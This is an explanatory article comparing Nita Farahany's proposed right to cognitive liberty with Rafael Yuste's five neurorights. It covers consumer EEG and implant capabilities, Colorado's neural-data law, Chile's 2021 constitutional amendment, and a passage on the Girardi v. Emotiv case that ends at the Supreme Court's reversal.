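# Nita Farahany, Rafael Yuste and the debate over neurorights

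## The technology, the law and the people in the dispute

Neurorights are proposed rights that would protect the brain and mind. The proposals respond to the spread of neurotechnology, devices and methods that record, interpret or alter the activity of the brain or nervous system. Hospitals have used such devices for decades. Companies now also sell them to consumers and employers and collect neural data, the measurements the devices take from the nervous system.

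Two American professors lead the best-known campaigns. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, wants governments to adopt five neurorights. Nita Farahany, who teaches law and philosophy at Duke University, argues for a single right to cognitive liberty, or self-determination over one's own brain and mental experiences. She would secure it mainly by reinterpreting existing rights. Chile was the first country to act, amending its constitution in 2021. How much protection people need depends partly on what the devices can do, which varies widely.

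### From scalp voltage to a fatigue score

When large groups of neurons near the surface of the brain fire together, they produce a faint voltage on the scalp, which electroencephalography (EEG) records. A hospital cap may carry dozens of electrodes, while consumer headbands typically have one to four recording channels, according to the review *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*. The recording is a wavering line with no obvious meaning, so someone has to work out which of its features correspond to which mental states.

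Al Imran, Karmakar and Nasirzadeh did this for tiredness in *Simultaneous detection of physical and mental fatigue using limited-channel EEG* (2026). They recorded 12 people wearing a Muse S, a consumer headband with four electrodes, while resting, exercising on a treadmill and doing a mentally tiring task. The participants also scored their own fatigue. The researchers cut each signal into ten-second windows and calculated 16 numbers per window, including the average voltage, several measures of irregularity and the strength of the brain's rhythms in standard frequency bands. They averaged the windows from each stage of the session and labelled the stage "fatigued" if the person's score passed a threshold. Then they fitted a classifier, a statistical rule that finds the boundary between the two labels and labels a new recording according to which side it falls on.

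The output is therefore an estimate of how tired the wearer would say they were. To see how well the rule worked on new people, Al Imran and colleagues tested it each time on a person whose data they had left out of the fitting. Their preferred version, which used only two electrodes, caught 30 of 33 fatigued samples. It also flagged 33 of the 75 samples from people who were not fatigued, so more than half of its alarms were false. Labelling every sample alert would have given a slightly higher overall accuracy (69% against 67%). The researchers deliberately accepted this trade-off because they considered a missed case on a building site worse than a false alarm, though a worker sent home by mistake might disagree.

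Estimates of attention work in much the same way and are also less accurate for new people. Beiramvand, Koivula and Lipping (2026), in *Practical flow state detection*, recorded 45 people with two consumer headsets and tried to distinguish absorbed play of the video game Tetris from rest. Accuracy was 97% when the same people supplied both the training data and the test data, and 75% on people new to the system. Even the lower figure may overstate how well the headsets detect absorption, because participants rested with their eyes closed, and closing the eyes changes the EEG markedly whatever a person is thinking about.

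In an interview with the Carnegie Council on the day she published her 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain*, Farahany said that more than 5,000 companies use SmartCap, an Australian system that puts EEG sensors into hard hats and caps to monitor fatigue in miners, factory workers and truck drivers. She said it picks up basic states such as fatigue, attention and boredom, not anyone's inner monologue, but added that a well-chosen prompt can reveal more. The brain produces a signal called the P300 when a person recognises something, and Farahany said that police in several countries use it to question suspects by showing them details of a crime that only a participant or an investigator would know.

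### Scanners, implants and stimulators

The skull blurs the electrical signal, which limits every headband. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) avoids the problem by tracking blood flow, which increases where neurons are more active. It covers the whole brain, but blood responds slowly, and the person has to lie inside a large hospital scanner. In *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) conclude that fMRI can recover the gist of language a person hears or reads, usually after hours of recording from that person, but that it is too slow to work as a speech aid.

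Mental images are harder still to reconstruct. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) reviewed attempts to do so. Every reconstruction that researchers could score against a target image came from fMRI and was of a picture the person had seen earlier and was now recalling. Scores for imagined pictures were 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points below those for pictures in view. Modern image generators can also produce a photorealistic picture with very little information from the brain signal, so a striking result may owe more to the generator than to the person's brain activity. Khajehnejad and colleagues raise a similar doubt about producing free text from EEG, where a language model can supply fluent sentences that the recording does not support.

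Implants give by far the best signal, because surgeons place the electrodes on or in the brain itself, close enough in some designs to register single neurons. The strongest result so far comes from one 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which had paralysed him and badly impaired his speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls speech movements, as Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. As he tried to talk, software estimated every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he was attempting, and a language model assembled the sounds into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. When he repeated sentences shown on a screen, the system got 99.2% of the words right.

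Over nearly two years of everyday use at home, he produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, but he rated only 53.3% of them as exactly right without correction. He was a strict judge and often ran several sentences together. Comparable implants don't work as well for everyone. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a patient with near-total paralysis whose implant got 22% of words wrong with a vocabulary of only 50. With an unrestricted vocabulary, the error rate was 48% in the best session block.

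Both of these people were trying to speak, and the implants picked up the attempt. Detecting silent thought is a different task, but Goldman (2025), in *Study of promising speech-enabling interface offers hope for restoring communication*, reported that a Stanford University team had detected inner speech in patients with impaired speech. Khajehnejad and colleagues caution that the signals of imagined speech are weaker and more variable than those of attempted speech. Few people have such devices. The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* reported that in June 2026 at least 21 patients, all of them in research, had an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, and that China had approved the first commercially available implant of this type earlier that year.

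The devices discussed so far read the brain, but others alter it. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, describe a range of these, from deep brain stimulation, in which a surgically implanted electrode delivers pulses that relieve the tremor of Parkinson's disease, to cheap consumer kits intended to improve performance by passing a weak current through the scalp. Reading the brain puts mental privacy at risk, meaning a person's protection against others obtaining or using information about their mental states without permission. Altering it puts mental integrity at risk, meaning the protection of the mind against harmful or unwanted interference. Some devices do both, and a lawyer has to consider each function separately.

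### How human rights law changes

The main global treaty on these matters is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 173 states have joined. Article 17 protects privacy and Article 18 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, but neither mentions the brain. The treaty binds governments, not companies, so protection against a headset maker has to come through legislation or court rulings.

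States can fill a gap by writing a new treaty or by adding a protocol, a supplementary agreement, to an old one. This gives the clearest text, but it is slow and binds only the states that ratify it. A quicker route is a general comment, in which the expert body that monitors a treaty sets out how it interprets an existing right. No state has to sign it. General comments do not formally bind governments, though courts and officials often give them weight. Yuste, Genser and Herrmann, in *It’s Time for Neuro*, an essay written around 2021, asked the United Nations to pursue both routes. They complained that the existing general comment on Article 17 mentions neither technology nor the privacy of a person's thoughts. They are right about thoughts but wrong about technology, since the 1988 comment discusses personal information held on computers and in data banks.

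Courts can also extend the law by reinterpreting existing text to cover new facts. In 2018, the US Supreme Court relied on a constitutional provision from 1791 when it held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to obtain a mobile phone's location history. But a court has to wait for a suitable case, and its ruling applies only within its jurisdiction. Finally, a country can amend its own constitution, as Chile did. National judges must then apply the amendment, but it doesn't protect people in other countries.

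Whichever route a country takes, much depends on how strong the resulting right is. A relative right, such as privacy, gives way to a sufficiently strong public reason. Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, so police with a proper warrant may search a house. An absolute right allows no exceptions. Very few rights are absolute, and the standard example is the ban on torture. Ienca (2021) points out in *On Neurorights* that the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, also treats freedom of thought as absolute. The Committee permits no limits on what people think or believe, though governments may restrict how people act on a belief in public.

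The outcome of a case over a compulsory brain scan could depend on whether the scan violates freedom of thought or intrudes only on privacy. A government can try to justify an intrusion on privacy by citing public safety, but it cannot justify a violation of freedom of thought on any grounds. It is far from obvious that a fatigue score from a hard hat reveals a "thought" in the sense of Article 18.

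### From cognitive liberty to neurorights

The idea of a right over one's own mind is centuries old, but the modern argument began in the early 2000s with two American writers, Richard Glen Boire and Wrye Sententia. According to Ienca, Boire came to the subject through the ethics of brain imaging and mind reading, and Sententia through the debate over cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or devices to improve mental performance. Sententia defined cognitive liberty as people's right to govern their own consciousness, including the brain chemistry that produces their thoughts. Her definition protects people from interference by others and leaves them free to change their own minds by whatever means they like. Both writers called cognitive liberty a fundamental right, though neither could point to a court that had recognised it.

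Farahany, who works on the law and ethics of the biosciences, looked at what courts had recognised. She sat on President Obama's commission on bioethics from 2010 to 2017, and in 2012 she published two articles on the US Constitution. "Searching Secrets" dealt with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, and "Incriminating Thoughts" with the Fifth Amendment rule that nobody has to testify against themselves. American courts had long separated testimony, which the government cannot compel, from physical evidence such as a blood sample, which it often can. A brain recording fits neither category well, because it is physical evidence that may reveal what somebody knows.

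Farahany proposed sorting evidence into four kinds instead: evidence that identifies a person, evidence the body produces automatically, evidence already stored in some record, and evidence the person utters. When she applied existing doctrine to the four, only utterances were reliably safe from compulsion under the Fifth Amendment. An automatic response like the P300 might not be protected, and a memory might not be either if courts treated it like a diary written before the investigation began. The gap she found might one day let the police take information from a suspect's brain that they could not make the suspect say.

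Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, then both at the University of Basel or nearby Zurich, moved the question from one country's constitution to international law. In April 2017 they argued that existing human rights might not be enough and identified four new ones:

- cognitive liberty, understood much as Sententia had understood it;
- mental privacy, which would cover both the collection of neural data and the drawing of conclusions about the mind from it;
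- mental integrity, against harmful manipulation of brain activity;
- psychological continuity, against changes imposed by others that disrupt a person's sense of who they are.

Ienca credits this work with introducing the word "neuroright". He is describing his own contribution, but the dates support him. The better-known paper, "Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI", appeared in *Nature* about seven months later, in November 2017. Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering coordinated its 25 authors, who named four areas of concern (privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias) and called for clauses protecting neurorights in international treaties. Ienca objects that the paper left the rights without a theoretical justification or clear boundaries, but concedes that it influenced the public and legislators far more than earlier legal scholarship had, because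 its authors were campaigning for a change in policy.

Yuste came to the campaign with a reputation for building neurotechnology. He led the researchers who pressed for the BRAIN Initiative, the large US neurotechnology research programme that Obama announced in 2013, and his own laboratory uses light to record and activate chosen neurons in mice. In 2016 his group reported that repeatedly activating a set of neurons together had trained them to fire as a unit. In a 2019 experiment, the researchers taught mice to lick a spout when they saw a particular pattern of stripes, and identified the neurons that responded to it. They then activated some of those neurons with no stripes on the screen, and the mice licked as if they had seen the pattern.

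Yuste has said in interviews that this power over an animal's behaviour alarmed him. He and his colleagues concluded, "What can be done with mice today could be done with humans tomorrow." Such control over humans may be some way off. The mice had neurons genetically modified to respond to light, and the researchers worked through a window in the skull, with a microscope aimed at a small patch of brain. No consumer device does anything similar. Still, the experiments are hard to dismiss as evidence that perception and behaviour can, in principle, be controlled from outside.

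Yuste's advocacy led to the Neurorights Initiative at Columbia, which Ienca calls the first institutional think tank on the subject. The Neurorights Foundation grew out of it as a separate advocacy organisation, with Yuste as chair and Jared Genser, an international human rights lawyer, as co-founder.

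## One right or five: how the two proposals would work

Farahany and Yuste agree about the danger. In the opening chapter of her book, available online as Macmillan's *The Last Fortress*, Farahany names him among the scholars who share her concerns. They disagree about what the protection should consist of and how far it should extend beyond the nervous system.

### The five neurorights

The Neurorights Foundation has reworded its list more than once. Its current website sets out five rights, roughly as follows:

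- Mental privacy: people must be able to shield data about their mental activity from unwanted disclosure.
- Identity, earlier called personal identity: people must have control over their mental integrity and sense of self.
- Agency, earlier called free will: people must be free to think for themselves and choose what they do.
- Fair access to mental augmentation: national and international guidelines must ensure that the benefits of neurotechnology reach people justly.
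- Protection from algorithmic bias: people must have protection against prejudices that technologies introduce or amplify.

Mental privacy would affect companies most directly. An older version of the list, in SharpBrains' *Will these five NeuroRights help harness emerging neurotechnologies for the common good?* (2020), called for strict regulation of the sale, commercial transfer and use of neural data. Spichak (2025) reports in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* that the Foundation examined the user agreements of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 gave the company enough rights over the data to sell it. Because strict regulation is not a ban, legislators would still have to decide which sales to allow.

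The rights to identity and free will deal mainly with devices that alter the brain. In the 2020 wording, the right to identity would have barred technology from disrupting a person's sense of self or blurring the line between their own mental processing and a machine's input. Taken literally, this wording might have outlawed speech implants that rely on a language model, because nobody can say exactly which parts of a sentence come from the user and which come from the software. The current wording gives control to the individual instead, which is better for patients who want such a device. The right to free will would forbid anyone from using neurotechnology to steer a person's decisions, as Yuste's laboratory did with mice.

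Fair access and protection from bias require governments to act, not just to refrain from interfering. If a device ever improves healthy people's memory, fair access would commit states to guidelines on who gets the device, but would not entitle anyone to it. On bias, Yuste and colleagues imagine a hiring algorithm that discriminates against an applicant because it has misread her brain data. Someone would presumably have to test for and correct such errors, but the Foundation's list does not assign that duty to anyone.

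To get the rights adopted, Yuste and colleagues wanted the UN to begin with a commission of human rights lawyers and neuroscientists to agree on a definition. Special advisers would investigate alleged misuse. The treaty or protocol would come later, along with general comments, a special rapporteur to visit countries and publish findings, and possibly a new UN agency. Without waiting for the UN, the Foundation helped shape Chile's amendment and worked with the Colorado Medical Society on a state privacy bill. Yuste testified for the bill in March 2024, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB24-1058* (2024).

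The Neurorights Foundation has also changed how it describes its proposal. An earlier version of its home page carried the slogan "New Human Rights for the Age of Neurotechnology", and a later version dropped the word "New". Around 2021, Yuste and colleagues wrote of "the need for new human rights to be created", but in a footnote to its current list the Foundation states that neurorights "are not new human rights" and that they rest on existing treaties or can come from further interpretation of them. The change brings the Foundation much closer to Farahany's legal method, but it may not be complete. The Foundation still called for a "novel protection framework" on the later home page, and Yuste told Spichak in 2025 that existing rights do not adequately cover these concerns.

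### Farahany's single right

In *The Battle for Your Brain*, a 2024 Judicature interview, Farahany defined cognitive liberty as a right "to access and change our brains" and to be protected from others doing so. She builds it from three components of unequal strength.

Mental privacy is the broadest. It covers whatever a sensor can reveal about a person's mental life, including tiredness and mood, but it is only a relative right, meaning it can be limited when there is sufficient justification.

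Because freedom of thought is absolute, Farahany defines it narrowly, as protection for the words and images in a person's mind against interception, manipulation and punishment. She does not think neuromarketing violates it when, for example, a company scans volunteers' brains to find out which advertisement holds their attention. She is much more worried about marketers using "dream incubation" without full consent, which involves playing sounds to people who are half asleep to plant associations with a product. She admits that the line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw.

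The absolute component will also cover more as decoding improves. Farahany assured readers in her book that the devices were not reading minds. After researchers used generative AI to reconstruct whole sentences from brain recordings, she said in the Judicature interview that she no longer thought that was true.

Her third component, self-determination, is relative, like mental privacy, but it gives people freedoms as well as protecting them from others. In the Carnegie Council interview she called cognitive liberty "not just a right from; it is a right to". She argued that people know their blood pressure and cholesterol but almost nothing about their own brain activity. She wants them to have access to their brain recordings, the conclusions companies draw from those recordings and some account of the algorithms used. They would also have the right to speed up their brains, slow them down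 or try to erase a painful memory. Her everyday examples of changing one's brain are drinking a glass of wine and deciding to go to law school.

### The legal route, and whether the right is new

Under Farahany's proposal, the UN Human Rights Committee would first write a general comment declaring that existing rights imply a right to cognitive liberty. In the interview, Farahany spoke of rights in the Universal Declaration, the UN's non-binding 1948 statement, but the Committee interprets the Covenant, so in practice the comment would have to rest on the Covenant's articles.

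Once the umbrella right was in place, the Committee would reinterpret three existing rights under it. The right to privacy in Article 17 would expressly include mental privacy. Freedom of thought in Article 18, which lawyers have mostly applied to religion and belief, would also protect thoughts against decoding and manipulation. Self-determination would become a right that individuals can claim. The Committee could make these changes through general comments and its opinions in particular cases.

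Farahany wants one new named right, cognitive liberty, and new readings of three existing rights. When her Carnegie Council interviewer asked in March 2023 whether people would see her proposal as creating new rights, she answered that a declaration of cognitive liberty by the Committee "would be new". She went on, "What would not be new is updating each of those three rights". Spichak's report that Farahany "also thinks that new rights are needed" is less precise, and makes her position sound like the Foundation's original one.

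That works well enough for privacy and freedom of thought, which individuals already hold, but it is less convincing for self-determination. Article 1 of the Covenant gives that right to "all peoples", and its usual subject is the political status of nations. Giving it to individuals changes who holds the right, which is a bigger step than applying it to a new device. Farahany told Nautilus (*Will Neurotech Force Us to Update Human Rights?*, 2022) that the law has long recognised a collective right and now needs an individual one. She can also point to "informational self-determination", a person's control over data about themselves, which some legal systems already recognise. But that precedent gives much stronger support to a right to see one's brain data than to a right to change one's brain.

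A general comment would not bind a headset maker, so Farahany wants national laws to follow. These would reverse the usual terms of service by giving customers the rights to their data from the start and requiring companies to get explicit consent for each use. She would add tax incentives for companies that depend on advertising, since she doubts they would give up a profitable business for the sake of cognitive liberty. In the United States, she chairs a committee on mental privacy at the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states. The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech* describes the committee as working on a proposal for state rules.

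### Where the two lists fail to match

| Neuroright | Nearest part of cognitive liberty | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Mental privacy, plus freedom of thought for words and images in the mind | Close, but only Farahany says which part is absolute |
| Personal identity | Self-determination and freedom of thought | Partial: both oppose imposed change, and Farahany also spells out a right to change oneself |
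| Free will | Freedom of thought and self-determination | Partial: Farahany's absolute protection covers manipulation of thoughts, not every influence on a decision |
| Fair access to mental augmentation | Self-determination | Poor: people may enhance themselves, but nobody has to share out the means |
| Protection from bias | No direct equivalent | Poor: a person can see and challenge their own results, but unequal treatment of groups needs other law |

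The last two rows fit poorly because cognitive liberty concerns what one person may do and what others may not do to them, whereas fair access and bias depend on comparing people. Farahany did mention "access to technology" to Nautilus as part of the positive right, but not who would pay for it. She told Judicature that her cognitive liberty "doesn't trade off with yours". That is plausible for privacy but doubtful for enhancement, because if half the applicants for a job can afford sharper concentration, the other half are worse off than before. The Foundation at least recognises the problem in its list, even if guidelines would be a weak remedy.

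Conversely, none of the five neurorights expressly entitles people to obtain their own brain data, a right that is central to Farahany's proposal.

### Neural data, or any data about the mind

Farahany's clearest practical disagreement with the Foundation is over the Colorado bill. The governor signed it on 17 April 2024 and it took effect on 7 August, according to Plural Policy's *HB 24-1058* (2024). It adds neural data to the "sensitive data" that receive extra protection under the state's privacy act. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) defines neural data as information that comes from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process. Other measurements of the body count only if someone uses or intends to use them for identification.

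A virtual reality headset might contain an EEG sensor and a camera pointed at the wearer's eyes, and the company might use both to work out what interests the wearer. Colorado protects the EEG recording but not the eye tracking, unless the company uses it to identify the wearer. In *Beyond neural data*, Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) object that the legislature protected neural data because they can reveal health, emotions and mental states, and that this reason applies equally to eye movements. They blame lawmakers' habit of borrowing definitions from science, and lobbyists who got the original, broader definition narrowed.

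The drafting may cause a further problem. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Protect Privacy of Biological Data*, describes neural data as a kind of biological data, and the identification limit applies to biological data. A company could therefore argue that the limit also applies to neural data. On that reading, the law would not cover most of what EEG headsets do, even though it was written with them in mind. But the bill's opening declaration lists the two kinds of data separately, and Magee and colleagues read the bill as protecting neural data however they are used, which is surely what the legislature intended.

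Magee and colleagues would replace the category of neural data with "cognitive biometric data", which covers neural data plus other biometric sensor data, such as heart rate and eye tracking, that someone could use to infer mental states. They reviewed the privacy policies of 17 companies that make brain–computer interfaces, virtual reality headsets or fitness wearables. Only one headset maker, Magic Leap, explicitly guaranteed that biometric information stayed on the device.

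For places without adequate law they propose a minimum standard, based on a survey of 23 jurisdictions. It consists of rules that most of those jurisdictions already apply to sensitive data:

- companies need opt-in consent (17 jurisdictions);
- they may collect only what a stated purpose requires (22);
- people can see, correct and sometimes delete their data (22);
- companies must store the data securely (all 23).

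As a matter of design, they also want devices to process raw data locally or encrypt them from end to end.

Critics could object that the category is too broad to administer, since almost anything a smartwatch records could help somebody infer a mood. Magee and colleagues reply that laws on biometric identification involve similar uncertainty and that regulators can issue guidance on unclear cases. That is fair, but regulators would have to settle many such cases.

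The definition may also be too narrow. It still depends on a sensor, so it seems to leave out what people type and watch. Yet Farahany told the Carnegie Council that a person's TikTok use may currently reveal more about their mind than brain-sensing earbuds would. Pintarelli and Oxley's *Beyond neural data* (2025), an article with the same main title, also calls for protection against inferences across technologies. Pintarelli is a Brazilian state attorney, and Oxley heads the implant company Synchron, which has a commercial interest in rules that do not single out implants.

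Supporters of laws on neural data have a serious case. Yuste and colleagues argue that people produce most brain data unconsciously and cannot control what they give away. The same is true of a pulse or a dilating pupil, so this distinguishes brain data less clearly than they suggest. A better, practical argument is that a regulator can usually tell whether a recording came from the nervous system, and a law with that boundary will not spread to every observation from which one person might guess another's mood. Horiuchi (2026) makes this point in *Governing Mental-State Inference* before arguing for a different approach.

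Horiuchi imagines an employer who receives a score marking a job applicant as emotionally unstable. It makes little difference to the applicant whether the score came from a headset or from old social media posts, but a law on neural data covers only the headset. His rule would apply whenever people treat a technology's output, such as a score or label, as evidence about an identifiable person's mind. The employer's duties would depend on how the score is used and what the applicant would lose by refusing. A neural source would still matter, because an implant or constant monitoring can justify extra safeguards. Horiuchi presents the scheme as a way of classifying cases, and nobody has yet tested it on real ones.

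José M. Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reaches a similar conclusion with scientists in mind. In *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026), he argues that rules based on use can protect the people who supply brain data without halting basic research. Laboratories have difficulty sharing recordings because American states define neural data in different ways. A rule based on use could treat a university's archive of brain scans differently from an employer's file of the same scans, while a rule based on source usually needs exemptions to make that distinction.

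### A driver and a headband

Suppose a haulage company tells its drivers to wear an EEG headband that sounds an alarm when a driver seems tired and sends a fatigue score to a supervisor. Drivers who refuse get no shifts.

Under Farahany's proposal, the driver has a right to mental privacy by default, and the company has to justify any exception. Discussing workplace fatigue monitoring in the Nautilus interview, she said that exceptions "have to be legally carved out" and that workers would need full information and robust consent. Consent gives the driver little protection here, since a driver who will lose work by refusing is hardly free to refuse. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) warns that treating neural data as a tradable asset could make handing it over a normal condition of employment. The company would therefore need a law that permits the monitoring, and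 road safety is a strong reason for passing one.

The strength of that reason depends on whether the headband works, which is doubtful because Al Imran and colleagues' classifier raised so many false alarms. The company would also have to explain why the supervisor needs the score when an alarm in the cab might prevent the same accidents. Farahany told Spichak that cognitive biometric data should stay on the device that collects them, which favours using the alarm without sending the supervisor a score.

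Freedom of thought would probably not help the driver, because tiredness is neither a word nor an image in the mind. It would apply if the company showed drivers photographs of union organisers and looked for the P300, a brain signal of recognition. The company could not then justify the practice on safety grounds, because the right is absolute. Self-determination would entitle the driver to see the scores and learn how the software produced them. The company would also need new permission to use the data for another purpose, such as predicting when drivers are likely to be productive. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that such devices can make these predictions, and that California's companies, unions and lawmakers are already fighting over how employers may use the results.

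Under the five neurorights, the driver would rely mainly on mental privacy, because the driver does not want the score sent to the supervisor. The Foundation does not specify in its list who has to justify what. If a court treats the right as an interpretation of Article 17, as the Foundation suggests in a footnote, it would ask whether the interference is arbitrary or unlawful, and the result may be much the same as under Farahany's proposal. A new treaty or statute could set a stricter test. Identity and free will would matter only if the headband also stimulated the brain, say to keep the driver awake. Fair access has no obvious application.

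The neuroright to protection from bias could change the outcome. Suppose the electrodes make poorer contact through thick or curly hair, so some drivers get more false alarms and lose more shifts. This right would address that pattern directly. Under cognitive liberty, a driver could demand the data and challenge a faulty score, but might never learn that colleagues with similar hair had the same trouble. The driver would also need ordinary discrimination law.

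Suppose the company replaces the headband with a dashboard camera that estimates fatigue from eyelid movements. The supervisor receives the same score, but the company no longer collects neural data. A law like Colorado's would not cover the camera's measurements unless the company used them for identification. Even with the headband, it would be little use to the driver, because Colorado's privacy act excludes people acting as employees from its definition of a consumer. The Foundation's current wording on "mental activity" might cover the camera's measurements, but its 2020 wording, which referred to data from measuring neural activity, would not. Farahany's definition of cognitive biometric data would include them. If the company used steering patterns alone, her definition might not apply, but Horiuchi's still would as long as the company treated the result as evidence of the driver's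 mental state.

Horiuchi would put all three versions in his strictest category of permitted practices, because the score affects employment and refusing has serious consequences for drivers. The company would have to validate the system for its actual use, let a human reviewer overrule it and, where feasible, offer drivers an alternative that makes no inference about their minds. He would also require collective oversight, for instance by a works council. Neither Farahany's proposal nor the Foundation's gives workers that kind of say, though Farahany has described how effective it was at one Australian mine. She told the Carnegie Council that the workers' union there had to agree to new technology before the company could introduce it, and that the union kept SmartCap out.

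## Chile's 2021 constitutional amendment and its first court case

Chile's amendment, Law 21.383, adds a single paragraph to Article 19, the constitution's list of rights. The paragraph is under number 1, which already protected life and physical and psychological integrity. People often overstate what the amendment contains.

The first of the amendment's two sentences requires scientific and technological development to be "at the service of people" and to respect life and physical and mental integrity. Article 19, number 1 of the constitution already used the same Spanish phrase, *integridad física y psíquica*, so the sentence adds a principle about technology but doesn't protect anything new. The second sentence leaves Congress to set, by statute, the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using technology on people. That statute "must especially protect brain activity, as well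 as the information from it".

These quotations come from Michael Russo's English translation of *Law No. 21.383* (Official Journal of the Republic of Chile, 2021). The translation misleadingly refers to the use of technology "by people", but the Spanish *en las personas* means use on them. The clause concerns what others do to a person and contains nothing like Farahany's right to change one's own brain.

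The paragraph names none of the five neurorights, which cover identity, free will, fair access, bias and mental privacy, though protecting information from the brain comes close to mental privacy. It sets Congress no deadline. As Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák point out in *Acerca de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral* (2021), the paragraph also doesn't make clear who must comply, because it refers only generically to scientific and technological development.

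People can go to court without waiting for the statute. Chile has a fast procedure called the protection action, in which a court of appeals can stop an unlawful or arbitrary act that violates certain constitutional rights, including those in number 1.

### How Congress rewrote the proposal

The idea of neurorights reached Chile through Congreso Futuro, a science festival that the Senate organises. Yuste spoke there in 2017 at the invitation of members of parliament, and *Acerca de la protección constitucional de los neuroderechos* (López Silva and Madrid, 2022) dates his collaboration with the Chilean government from that visit. His main ally was Senator Guido Girardi, who chaired the Senate's committee on future challenges. According to *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, Girardi brought Yuste in to testify and advise on drafting. The Neurorights Foundation reports in *NeuroRights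 in Chile* that it worked with the Senate, the science minister and the Pontifical Catholic University.

On 7 October 2020, Girardi and four other senators filed a constitutional amendment and a companion bill. The official record, Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), reproduces their explanatory text, which set out Yuste's five rights as "new human rights". Neither their proposed amendment nor the one eventually adopted listed the five rights, but theirs was much stronger. It would have forbidden anyone to use technology to increase, diminish or disturb a person's integrity without due consent, though a statute could have limited the right.

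The Senate approved the amendment in principle on 16 December 2020, with 37 of the 43 sitting senators in favour. Francisco Huenchumilla voted yes but reminded his colleagues that the constitution already protected psychological integrity, and asked the committee to hear from professors of constitutional law. José Miguel Insulza, who had abstained, said he shared Huenchumilla's doubts but then changed his vote to yes.

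In January 2021, President Sebastián Piñera proposed replacing the whole text of the amendment with one sentence requiring science and technology to serve people and respect their integrity. Girardi instead wanted to declare the brain inviolable, allow access to neural activity only with consent and in cases set by law, and add neural data to the constitution's privacy clause. The compromise kept the President's principle, required Congress to legislate, and reduced Girardi's prohibitions to a requirement that the law take special care to protect brain activity and information from it.

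Yuste told the committee that the changes strengthened the proposal and made it more precise. That seems inconsistent with the text, which had lost its only enforceable ban. Lorena Donoso, a professor of law and technology, supported the text for a different reason. She opposed adding "mental" to "physical and psychological" because judges might then conclude that the paragraph was only about neurorights.

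The Senate passed the compromise on 21 April 2021 with 39 votes. That version only required the statute to "tend especially" towards protecting brain activity. Congress later made protection a firm requirement and added the word "restrictions". A joint committee of the two chambers reported on 21 September, according to Senado's *Sesión 76ª* (2021), and the Chamber of Deputies gave its final approval on 29 September. Marca Chile's *Chile passes law to protect “neuro-rights” or brain rights* (2021) reported 121 votes in favour and five abstentions. Piñera signed the law on 14 October, and the official gazette published it on 25 October.

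The Neurorights Foundation describes the amendment in its timeline as a law "establishing the rights to personal identity, free will and mental privacy". That description fits the senators' explanatory text far better than the paragraph they passed.

### The statute Congress has not passed

The companion bill, number 13.828-19, was meant to supply the detail. *Sobre la conveniencia de incluir los neuroderechos en la Constitución* (López-Silva and Madrid, 2021) quotes two of its original prohibitions. The first would have banned any intervention in the brain through neurotechnology without free, express and informed consent, even in medicine. The second covered devices intended to access or manipulate neural activity if they could damage a person's psychological continuity or reduce their freedom to decide and, on its face, would have applied even if the person consented.

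The bill meant to give the amendment practical effect went to the Chamber of Deputies after the Senate approved it in detail in late 2021 (Senado de Chile, session record, 2022). *Neurorights in Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, accepted July 2025) still called the bill pending, and *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* describes it as stalled. There is no report that it had passed by late 2026, five years after the amendment.

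General data protection law fills part of the gap. Law 19.628 of 1999, which was in force at the time of the Emotiv case, covered information about an identified or identifiable person. It gave extra protection to sensitive data, but its list of such data didn't mention neural data. Law 21.719, published in December 2024, overhauls the 1999 law and creates a data protection agency. The new law's main provisions were due to take effect on 1 December 2026.

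The new law covers neural data that someone can link to a person, but it does not name them as a separate category. The data it treats as sensitive include health information, biometric data and a person's "human biological profile". An EEG recording used for diagnosis or identification should qualify as sensitive, but a company might dispute whether a fatigue score does. Like the previous law, the new one excludes truly anonymous data, and Emotiv's defence depended on that exclusion.

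### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi was the first person to test the amendment. He had used the Insight, a wireless EEG headset sold by the San Francisco company Emotiv. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024) report in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* that users had to accept a standard contract to use the device properly, that Emotiv stored their recordings in its cloud, and that Girardi could not export or import any record of his own brain data without a paid "PRO" account.

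He brought a protection action in Santiago. His complaint listed six dangers: someone might reidentify him, hack the data, reuse it without permission, sell it, use it for surveillance or collect it for purposes he had not accepted. He did not have to show that any of these had occurred. He also had a more concrete grievance, that Emotiv kept brain information for scientific and historical research even after a user closed the account. He based this on the 1999 law, which requires companies to take due care of personal data and lets people cancel or block its use.

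Emotiv replied that Girardi had given express consent and could withdraw it. It argued that the research data were anonymised, encrypted and stored separately from users' personal details, which made them statistical data that the 1999 law did not cover. It also said that the headset was not a medical product and posed no real health risk.

The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected the action. Girardi appealed, and on 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision.

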